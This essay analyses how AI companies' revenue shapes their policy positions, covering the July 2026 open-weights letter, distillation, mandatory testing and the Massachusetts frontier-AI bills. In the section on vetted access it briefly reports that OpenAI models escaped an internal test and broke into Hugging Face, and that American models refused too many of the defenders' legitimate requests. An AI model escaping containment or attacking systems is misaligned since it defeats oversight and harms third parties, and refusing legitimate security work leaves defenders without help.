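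Some theorists have shown that a listener can get two advisers to reveal everything by punishing disagreement. If their reports differ, the listener takes an action that both advisers dislike, so neither gains by lying. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and grants that the assumption is not necessarily realistic. In legislation, disagreement usually leads to no law, which often suits one of the parties.

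An official may also have a choice between a loyal adviser and a knowledgeable one. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, consider a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased expert, or both. If a leader who consults both finds that the expert has become more biased, it can be worth dropping the aligned adviser, because the expert is more truthful when consulted alone. If the bias rises further, the leader drops the expert instead. A government agency and an AI lab fit the two roles fairly well. But the model's leader wants only a good decision, whereas a minister who consulted a company and left out the government's own agency would have to explain that to the public.

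### Reputation and repeated dealings

In all these models the parties deal with each other once, whereas coalitions come back every year. This should make companies more honest, because officials will trust a company less after catching it in a lie. But *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that concern for reputation also distorts advice. In its model, the expert cares only about looking well informed, and the listener judges the expert by comparing the report with what later turns out to be true. The expert typically still doesn't report everything they know.

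Suppose that everyone is 90% sure that a certain kind of attack is harmless, and an expert whose evidence is right 70% of the time finds signs that it is harmful. Even then, the expert should be about 79% sure that the common view is right. Reporting the contrary evidence would probably make them look mistaken, so they repeat the common view, and the official never learns that the evidence exists. Academics and independent auditors with no commercial interest may also hold back to protect their reputations, so an official can't fully solve the problem of interested advice by hiring people without a stake.

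Reputation also works only when people can later find out who was right. If a company falsely claims that its product blocks certain attacks, the product will fail publicly, but there may never be a clear test of the claim that open models make a country safer over ten years.

The effect of repeated dealings depends on whether the adviser and the listener both stay. Lipnowski and Ravid cite Margaria and Smolin, who proved a "folk theorem" for the case where both stay for a long time, meaning that patient parties can sustain many different outcomes, good and bad. They also cite Best and Quigley, who found that when the adviser stays but the listeners keep changing, the adviser can credibly reveal only which of several groups the truth belongs to. Large AI companies are closer to the second case. Their policy staff may deal with the same committee for a decade while its members and aides change,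 and a new aide may have no record of what the company predicted last time.

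## Positions on open weights compared with members' revenue

An official can correct for an adviser's bias only if she knows its direction, and the easiest clue is how the adviser earns its money. A dispute over open weights in July 2026 was a fairly good test of whether revenue predicts an adviser's position. Within ten days, more than 270 companies and organisations signed the same text, including several that seemed unlikely to sign given how they earn their money.

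### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled a model called Kimi K3. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it could compete in some coding tests with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments by which developers charge), against $50 for Fable 5. At first Moonshot only sold access to K3, so nobody could download the model during the first eleven days of the quarrel. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

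On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials also discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. On 22 July, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over distillation, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build K3, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). A Moonshot manager denied the accusation and credited the company's own architecture, according to 吕's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026).

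Nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House on 23 July not to restrict open models. The next day, 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with much the same message. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft shepherded the letter, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading sellers of closed models, had not signed.

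OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google and SpaceX followed. Amazon signed on Monday 27 July, when Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 companies. Willison counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August. Anthropic, Apple, Oracle and Salesforce are not on that list, but press coverage of the missing companies was almost entirely about Anthropic.

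After the outcry, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to promoting American models, according to The Decoder's summary. Limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation in early August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Policy therefore moved towards what an industry had asked for, which meets part of Carpenter's test for regulatory capture. The test also requires evidence that the public interest differed from what the industry wanted, and in this case a ban would have suited a different part of the same industry.

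### What the signatories claimed

Much of the letter is about economics. Each of its main claims is listed below with the signatories who would earn the most if officials acted on it.

| Claim | Who would profit |
|---|---|
| Organisations can build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task | Start-ups, their investors and software companies that buy AI |
| Open weights create rivalry among model developers and in cloud services, chips and applications | Buyers, and challengers in each of those markets |
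| Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider | Hosting companies; sellers of servers, such as Dell |
| Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use | Security vendors; open-model developers |
| A few closed models would be single points of failure, and outsiders can find and fix flaws in open ones | Open-model developers and those who host their models |
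| Distillation is a widely used and legitimate technique | Developers that train on other companies' outputs |

People with no stake in the letter and one company that refused to sign it support the first three claims. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes the claims about safety and defence, and settling them requires technical tests.

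However, open weights don't guarantee low prices. K3's licence requires any company that sells hosted models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model soon after its release, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. A developer that gives away its weights may still have revenue to protect, and competition among hosts may cut fees more slowly than in the first section's invented market.

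The signatories ask policymakers for three things: wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. The request about compute has the most direct commercial value for the letter's two main promoters, though the press concentrated on the one about restrictions. If the government paid for researchers' compute, NVIDIA would sell more chips and Microsoft would rent out more data-centre capacity, whether researchers used open or closed models.

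The signatories place distillation in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, a passage Willison found surprising. They share the Linux Foundation's worry that officials will confuse distillation with misappropriation, and prefer "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to sweeping restrictions. They also grant that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, but don't say which efforts are unlawful. Anthropic had more reason than most to object, since it says competitors have distilled its models on an industrial scale, yet Amodei endorsed the call for targeted frameworks. Because both sides can agree to this wording, a signature is weak evidence of what either wants a law to prohibit.

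### What revenue predicts and what the companies did

"How a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI," according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The table compares the commercial interests from the first section with the signatures.

| Type of company | Revenue predicts | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Support | NVIDIA signed at launch; AMD and Intel later |
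| Cloud provider | Support, unless a stake in a closed lab outweighs it | Microsoft signed at launch; Google and Amazon within three days; Oracle was not on the list of 3 August |
| Closed-model lab | Opposition or silence | OpenAI and SpaceX signed within three days; Anthropic did not |
| Open-model developer | Support | Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI signed at launch |
| Security vendor | Little either way | CrowdStrike signed at launch; Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler later |
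| Venture investor | Support | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed at launch |
| Buyer of AI | Support | Box, Replit and ServiceNow signed at launch; Uber, Spotify and many others later |

On the evening of 24 July, the three leading sellers of closed models were the notable companies that had not signed, which fit the prediction well, but two of them had signed by the following Monday.

Most of the rows are weak evidence of whether money explains a company's position. Nearly every company that uses AI would like it to cost less, so a food-delivery company would probably sign whether it was thinking of its bills or of the public good. The closed labs are the best test because only they have a clear commercial motive not to sign, and for them the prediction failed more often than it held. Oracle rents out data centres and should have gained from cheaper models, but it may be missing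 from the list because nobody asked it to sign.

NVIDIA fits the prediction best, and Huang has made the complement argument from the first section himself. "Free AI should be great for chips", he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him more fully: "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

Huang was addressing investors as well as officials, which may explain why he volunteered his commercial motive to Washington even though doing so could seem to be against his interest. K3 had just unsettled chip stocks, and investors wanted to hear that cheap models would not reduce demand for chips. He talked to them about sales, while arguing to officials that restricting open models could leave America more vulnerable. Both statements may be true, but only the one about sales would help an investor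 value NVIDIA.

NVIDIA also plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to a securities filing described in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. 吕 reports that the sum includes computing infrastructure, staff and work with outside developers. Spending on this scale is much better evidence of NVIDIA's sincerity than a signature. But it mostly confirms that the company believes open models will sell chips, which would be just as good a reason to spend the money if it thought open weights made no difference to security.

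NVIDIA's interest is also narrower than its rhetoric about openness. The Decoder notes that NVIDIA's models are optimised for its own hardware and keep developers within its ecosystem, and cites reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips. An excellent free model that ran best on Huawei's chips would help customers as much as any other, but it might harm NVIDIA more than a closed model that ran on NVIDIA's chips. The letter does not distinguish between the two cases.

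### The companies that did not fit

Amazon signed a letter on open weights that Anthropic would not sign, although Amazon has invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that the company had offered open-weight models since 2023 on Bedrock, its service for renting models, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). The article adds that Bedrock also sells Anthropic's Claude, and that anything that narrows the catalogue hurts Bedrock.

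This commercial explanation is plausible, but it is easier to give after a company has taken a position than before. In the first section's invented market, a free model raised compute revenue from 900 to 1,950 and could cost the closed lab its entire revenue of 1,200. A cloud company that supplied 30% of the compute and owned 15% of the lab would gain 315 in compute revenue and lose 180 from its share of the lab's revenue, so it should support open weights. But if only 40% of the extra compute revenue is profit, and nearly all of the lab's fee is, the gain shrinks to 126, which is less than the loss, and the company should oppose them. An outsider who knew all of Amazon's investments but not its margins could not have predicted its position.

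Google is in a similar position because its mixed business includes the open-weight Gemma models. Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest shareholder, had more to lose from open weights than most of the original signatories. 吕 interprets its signature as a hedge that also keeps Microsoft from depending on a single closed supplier.

Revenue cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about the letter. Both companies depend on selling access to their proprietary models. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but The Decoder describes it as significantly weaker than OpenAI's proprietary ones. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them the same reason to reassure investors about their prices.

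OpenAI may have believed that a ban was wrong. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July, before there was a letter to sign, that he did not support one. But that belief may have been limited. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, published the same week, reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that advances in Chinese models were no argument against openness, but called for a national framework that the company had not spelled out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In another post, quoted by The Decoder, Ball described how officials could create just enough regulatory risk to make banks and other regulated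 companies avoid Chinese models without a formal ban.

A company could hold all of these views and still sign the letter, because its wording is so loose. The signatories oppose "premature" restrictions but don't say when a restriction would be timely. They never mention China or Moonshot, so a lab could support American open models, favour obstacles to Chinese ones and still agree with every line. When Amazon signed, Garman said that parts of the letter needed further definition.

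Signing also carried almost no risk, while refusing became riskier by the day. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said that the whole technology industry except Anthropic had come out for open source and that the others should watch Anthropic "like a hawk", as The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Google also depend on suppliers, partners and customers who had already signed. No source shows that any of these pressured them, but a company worried about its standing in Washington would have had reason to sign even if it disliked the text. An official should therefore give less weight to the signatures of 27 July than to those of 24 July, and the most weight to a detailed statement of what a company would accept.

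By the same reasoning, Anthropic's refusal seems more informative because it was unpopular, but it was not clearly against the company's commercial interest. Bill Gurley, another investor, pointed out that open weights compete with Anthropic's commercial strategy. The Next Web observed that no other company in the argument had suffered such a direct commercial injury, given the White House's charge that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model. Amodei's statement that he did not want a ban on Chinese models counts for more, because he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

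Axios notes that restrictions might hurt the closed labs too, because more expensive AI would slow adoption and put pressure on their margins. Revenue could therefore explain either choice, since a lab that signs may be protecting adoption and a lab that refuses may be protecting its prices. A prediction based on revenue is useful only if an official writes it down before she knows who has signed.

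### Companies whose business changed

Comparing companies at one moment cannot show whether their revenue shaped their views on open weights. A founder who thinks publishing weights is dangerous will start a closed lab, and the lab's revenue will then match an opinion the founder already held. Employees who disagree will tend to work elsewhere. Following a company over time is more useful, because it can show whether the company's argument changes before or after its business does.

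OpenAI's position has changed the most. When it was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released its first language model, GPT-1, openly. In February 2019 it released only a small version of GPT-2, warning that more capable models could power influence campaigns, and it withheld the full version until November. From GPT-3 onwards it kept the weights private. Björkegren reports that some observers suspect OpenAI became secretive just as its models became commercially useful.

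The order of events only partly supports this. OpenAI made its safety argument in February 2019, a month before it set up a company that could take investors' money and more than a year before it sold access to a model. But an organisation about to raise money knows it will need something to sell, and OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full while withholding the models it could charge for. It returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025. Some months earlier, just after a free model from DeepSeek shook the market, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history on open weights. Competition seems to have influenced OpenAI at that point more than any new evidence about safety.

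Meta came to openness partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its Llama model only to approved researchers. The weights leaked on 3 March, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. It released Llama 2 openly that July, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not make the full case for openness until a year later, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer and would spread power more widely. He also said that Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike the closed labs, it did not depend on selling access to them, so part of his argument rested on Meta's business model.

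Meta then moved away from openness. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 Zuckerberg had signalled that future models might not be fully open. Meta kept the first models in its next family, Muse Spark, closed, but still signed the letter at the letter's launch. 吕 quotes Zuckerberg as calling openness a positive force that keeps power from concentrating. In August 2026 Meta planned to open Muse Spark 1.2.

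This sequence has more than one possible explanation. Meta continued to say it believed in openness during a period when it did not practise it, so its position did not simply follow its products. But Meta may also have decided to open Muse Spark 1.2 before it signed the letter, in which case the letter helped prepare for a launch. Public dates show when a company announced something, but companies usually make the relevant decisions earlier and in private.

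SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has promised to open Grok, and its owner, Elon Musk, gave the letter his "full support" before SpaceX had signed it. SpaceXAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. A company that opens a model after replacing it gives researchers something useful and loses few sales. An official could gauge how strongly a closed lab believes in open weights by comparing the best model it sells with the best one it gives away.

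Anthropic's position on open weights matches its business, and neither has changed much, so its history can't show whether the position or the business came first. Its arguments about restrictions have been less constant. In June 2026 the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and it objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability. The Next Web compares this objection to the case against banning open weights, since in both a restriction would burden only those who obey it. The publication also gives the obvious reply that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and had not asked to publish one that nobody could recall.

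### What investors' reactions show about the stakes

Investors have no reason to favor a coalition and lose money when they misjudge who gains, so their reactions to new models might show how much is at stake. Björkegren studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025 (23 open and 24 closed) and measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The method accounts for the general trend in yields and for releases that fell close together.

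The rate on 30-year bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend after closed releases and 0.11 to 0.15 points above it after open releases. The statistical evidence for this gap is strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain and weakens in some of the checks. Neither the quality of the models nor the nationality of the open developers explained the pattern.

This suggests that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but it doesn't show who would gain. One possible reason is that open models let many more companies invest in their own AI, and those companies borrow to do it. That would fit Huang's argument that free models lead to more data centres. But Björkegren lists several other explanations, including that the releases merely coincided with other news. He also discloses a fellowship at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, though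 it is hard to see how his results would favour Microsoft.

Share prices should be more direct evidence about the coalition members, but they are less conclusive. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With later releases included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The estimates provide no firm evidence that open models raise or lower the value of any of these companies.

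In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, NVIDIA lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day. Quartz (2026) reported that K3 also rattled chip and AI shares by reviving the fear that cheaper models would undercut the case for spending so much on data centres. Investors apparently thought that NVIDIA was campaigning for something that would hurt it. Huang told Axios that the market had misunderstood both times.

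Both views can be reasonable, because a new model can cost customers less for two reasons. Its developer may charge less, or it may need less compute. In the invented market, the lower developer charge alone more than doubled compute revenue. If the open model also needs only half the compute per unit of work, customers pay 20 per unit and buy 80 units, and compute revenue is 1,200, still more than the 900 before the free model arrived. If it needs only a quarter of the compute, revenue drops to about 656, less than the chipmaker earned with the closed model. The chipmaker breaks even when the open model needs roughly 36% of the original compute. R1 and K3 were both open and inexpensive, so a fall in chip shares could reflect the efficiency investors saw in them rather than their licence.

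Moonshot's own experience supports Huang, at least on demand. Scientific American reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies use their own chips to serve the customers that Moonshot could not.

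## Positions on restricted access, distillation and mandatory testing

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic posted a statement in which Dario Amodei called for three measures instead of a ban on open models: tighter limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. David Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its sales. Amodei gave a security reason for each request, which officials can weigh against the company's commercial interest.

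### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks a ban on open weights would not help with any of these, because a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and criminals would ignore a rule about which models American businesses may use.

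The request about distillation mostly addresses the fear of authoritarian governments. Distilling a model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so Amodei argues that it lets Chinese developers partly evade limits on chips and come within a few months of the best American models. He also writes that distillation cannot make their models equal or superior, so by his account it shortens America's lead without ending it. A lab loses revenue well before its competitors catch up, because many customers will accept a model that is a few months behind if it costs much less. The commercial harm is therefore more certain than the security harm, although a government with a short lead has less room for mistakes.

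A narrow rule would mainly burden Chinese developers, while a broad one would also burden American developers and researchers who train on other models' outputs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating it this way could restrict even independently developed models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest legal theory in most cases. But terms of service bind only those who agreed to them, so the labs may have no contract claim against a developer who trains on outputs that somebody else collected. If so, a new law would give the labs a commercially valuable right they now lack, regardless of its effect on security.

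Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already share information about suspected copying of their models through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics find it awkward for Anthropic to object to copying, because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That inconsistency is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether copied models lack safeguards.

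Mandatory testing addresses the fear of misuse. Amodei wants developers to test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and universities. Near the frontier, the rule would be hardest on developers of open models. If tests found that a closed model could help someone make a pathogen, its developer could block such requests, watch for misuse and still release it. Users of an open model can remove those controls, so the same result might prevent an open model's release. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. A neutrally worded rule based on a correct assessment of the risk could still remove much of Anthropic's lowest-priced competition.

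Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to testing that only America requires. Such a rule could keep an untested Chinese model off American cloud services, which would help Anthropic's sales, but attackers could still download the model elsewhere. He accepts that testing must be global to work and hopes that China will cooperate, at least on biological weapons. Until it does, Anthropic would get the full commercial benefit of an American rule, while the rule would provide only part of the security benefit.

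### The capture charge

Sacks made his accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about fear of AI, and Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. He repeated the charge in August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, set out the reasoning behind it. It depends on five premises:

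1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Fear of those dangers leads governments to adopt strict rules.
3. Anthropic can comply with the rules more easily than its competitors can.
4. The rules therefore eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.
5. Anthropic asks for the rules in order to get this result.

Whether Anthropic exaggerates is a technical question that can't be settled by examining its motives. Its warnings are also not obviously good for business. Gavin Baker, an investor who criticised Amodei on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, complained that they turn the public against AI and feed opposition to data centres. Anthropic could profit from alarm that damages the industry only if its market share grew by more than the market shrank.

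Fear of AI has led some governments to act. California passed SB 53, a law on frontier models that Anthropic had endorsed. The White House instead backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which failed. The harshest federal measure so far, the export controls of June 2026, took Anthropic's own Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic has a strategy of frightening officials, it has harmed the company in Washington.

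On the cost of compliance, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. These exemptions only partly answer Sacks. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. The cost would also be negligible for OpenAI and Google. A developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue, a common threshold in state laws, would pay 4%, the largest share of any company covered. One just below the threshold would pay nothing.

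The exemption for less capable models is weaker evidence than it seems, because those models are not Anthropic's main competition. In the hypothetical market in the first section, the open model took the lab's revenue because it was equally good. Developers would lose the exemption at about the point where they began to threaten Anthropic's prices. The exemption refutes the claim that the rules Anthropic proposes would crush every start-up, but open models near the frontier would still have to pass the tests. Mishcon de Reya says a capability threshold is the right structure, but that AI labs shouldn't set it alone.

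Kahn defends regulation by pointing to San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite rules on food safety and labour. He grants that large chains probably comply more easily. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a rule that drove out a few of them could reduce choice more than one that closed fifty restaurants.

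### Belief and strategy

Anthropic's intentions are the hardest part of the charge to test. Amodei's best evidence is that he rejected a ban on Chinese open models while admitting that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. A company that cared only about revenue might have supported the ban or kept quiet. But he published the statement when most of the industry already opposed a ban and Anthropic was under attack for not joining the opposition. A company acting strategically might also have given up on a ban that seemed out of reach and kept asking for rules that provided part of the same benefit.

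Rejecting the ban under public attack is weaker evidence of sincerity than rejecting it in private beforehand. Suppose a sincere company would reject the ban 95% of the time, and a strategic one under public attack would do so 60% of the time. An official who began at even odds should then be 61% sure that Anthropic is sincere. If Anthropic had rejected the ban in private before the plan was public, when a strategic company might have done so only 15% of the time, the official could be 86% sure. Amodei says he has held these positions for many years, so his older writing deserves more attention than the July statement.

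Several other facts fit both explanations. Anthropic would complain about distillation whether it feared unsafe copies or cheap ones. It would also pay for polls in either case. It paid for MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,264 voters that the pollsters scheduled for release as the state's Senate took up an AI bill. When the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. It could have done so because it wanted strict rules only for others, or because it had examined the vulnerability and found it minor.

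Officials could look for better evidence in Anthropic's internal papers, which might show whether its staff estimated competitors' costs when they chose thresholds. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak of Anthropic's AI bill in October 2026 put the company on the defensive. A leaked draft is valuable evidence if its definitions differ from those the company defends in public. Officials could also offer a rule with the same security benefit but less commercial gain for the company, such as compulsory testing that the government provides free to developers of open models. A company worried about pathogens should accept that rule gladly, so an objection would suggest that it wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

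### Selling only to vetted customers

A lab can also restrict access to its own model without any law. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to secure their software. In June the government imposed a similar arrangement. Four days before the export controls ended, Anthropic was allowed to restore Mythos 5 only to a defined set of trusted partners, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On the same day, after discussions with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6.

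Vetting users gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. It also lets the lab know who its users are, watch for misuse and revoke anyone's access. These benefits last only until a comparable model is freely available.

A lab can use the same knowledge to set prices. Suppose that ten banks would each pay 100 for a model and 90 smaller companies would each pay 20. If the lab must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging 20, which brings in 2,000. If it vets all the customers and negotiates with each, it can earn up to 2,800. It can also forbid resale and distillation by contract, and refuse to sell to competitors. But if it admits only the ten banks, it earns 1,000, half of what it would earn by selling to everyone at 20.

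Vetting is therefore most profitable when the lab admits nearly everyone who can pay. A lab that turns away many paying customers gives up revenue, which is fairly good evidence that it fears misuse. The evidence is weaker if the lab lacks the compute to serve those customers, or expects that excluding them will delay copies of the model. To find out which purpose a programme serves, an official could ask how many applicants the lab rejected, why, and whether prices differ between customers.

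Anthropic kept this class of model restricted for only two months. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Two months is a plausible length both for a defenders' head start and for a staged launch that begins with the most valuable customers.

Defenders suffer when too few of them have access to a model or when its safeguards block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test for which the company had reduced their refusals, and broke into Hugging Face. According to the senators, Hugging Face then had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. Mishcon de Reya concludes that the attackers had better tools than the defenders, and suggests several levels of access with real accountability for professional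 users.

The senators also say that customers who can't predict whether they will keep access to American models may switch to Chinese ones. The share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June order. Government restrictions imposed without notice therefore seem to hurt closed labs, even though a lab can benefit from restrictions it designs itself.

### The Massachusetts bills

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, but in July 2026 they endorsed different versions of a frontier-safety law in Massachusetts, so their business model alone can't explain the difference. Axios reported both endorsements without naming the texts. *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which a House member proposed, matches the description of Anthropic's version. The most likely candidate for OpenAI's version is *Senate No. 3178*, the Senate committee's text of 16 July. On 23 July, a senator proposed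 strengthening that text with *Senate No. 3224*.

| Clause | Senate text of 16 July (probably OpenAI's) | House amendment (probably Anthropic's) | Senate amendment of 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | As on 16 July |
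| Published safety framework | Yes, including how the developer assesses a model's ability to automate AI research | Yes, with a named officer responsible and a yearly statement of compliance | As on 16 July |
| Separate public risk report | None; summaries at each release | Every 180 days | Every 180 days |
| Outside audit of compliance | None | Yearly, from July 2027 | Yearly, from January 2027 |
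| Outside evaluation of the models' dangers | None; the developer describes how it uses third parties | At least every 180 days | At least every 120 days |
| Evaluators' independence | No rule | No financial dependence; staff may not join the developer for a year | No financial dependence; evaluators disclose their funding |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same | Same |
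| Penalties, through the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation, or a court order to comply | As on 16 July |

Axios reported that the version OpenAI endorsed gave the attorney general no power to sue or impose penalties. The Senate text of 16 July does give the attorney general that power, and its fines for repeat violations are higher than those in the House amendment. Either Axios was mistaken or OpenAI had another draft in mind. Either way, the main difference is whether outsiders examine the models themselves.

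The House amendment also extends the heaviest duties to labs that spend more than $1 billion a year on research but have little revenue, which could include a well-funded challenger to Anthropic. This is in tension with Amodei's remark about giving smaller competitors an advantage, though such a lab could build a dangerous model before it had much revenue.

The Massachusetts Senate passed a bill requiring outside evaluations every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois's yearly audits to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

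OpenAI's warning has little support in the bill's text. Developers would have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing a risk report, but they could release a model without waiting for the result, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The evaluations might still take up engineers' time. Google's objection that no testing standards exist yet, reported in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), is stronger. Under the Senate amendment, evaluations could begin in January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators.

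Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would pay similar amounts for evaluators, so none of them would gain much over the others. Anthropic might gain a little, because it already documents and publishes much of its testing and presents itself to customers as the careful lab. Its support for mandatory testing is still better evidence of sincerity than its position on distillation, because complying would certainly cost it money, while any benefit is speculative. The law may never take effect. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the House passed its bill without any provisions on frontier AI, and that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

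### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI has asked for very different things since 2023:

- In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.
- In 2025 it opposed California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill and asked for more detailed disclosure of tests.
- In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability even if their models killed or badly hurt at least 100 people. Anthropic backed an opposing bill, according to Fortune (2026).
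- By May it had endorsed a different Illinois bill, which requires outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it too, as Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported.
- In August, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
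- In November it proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

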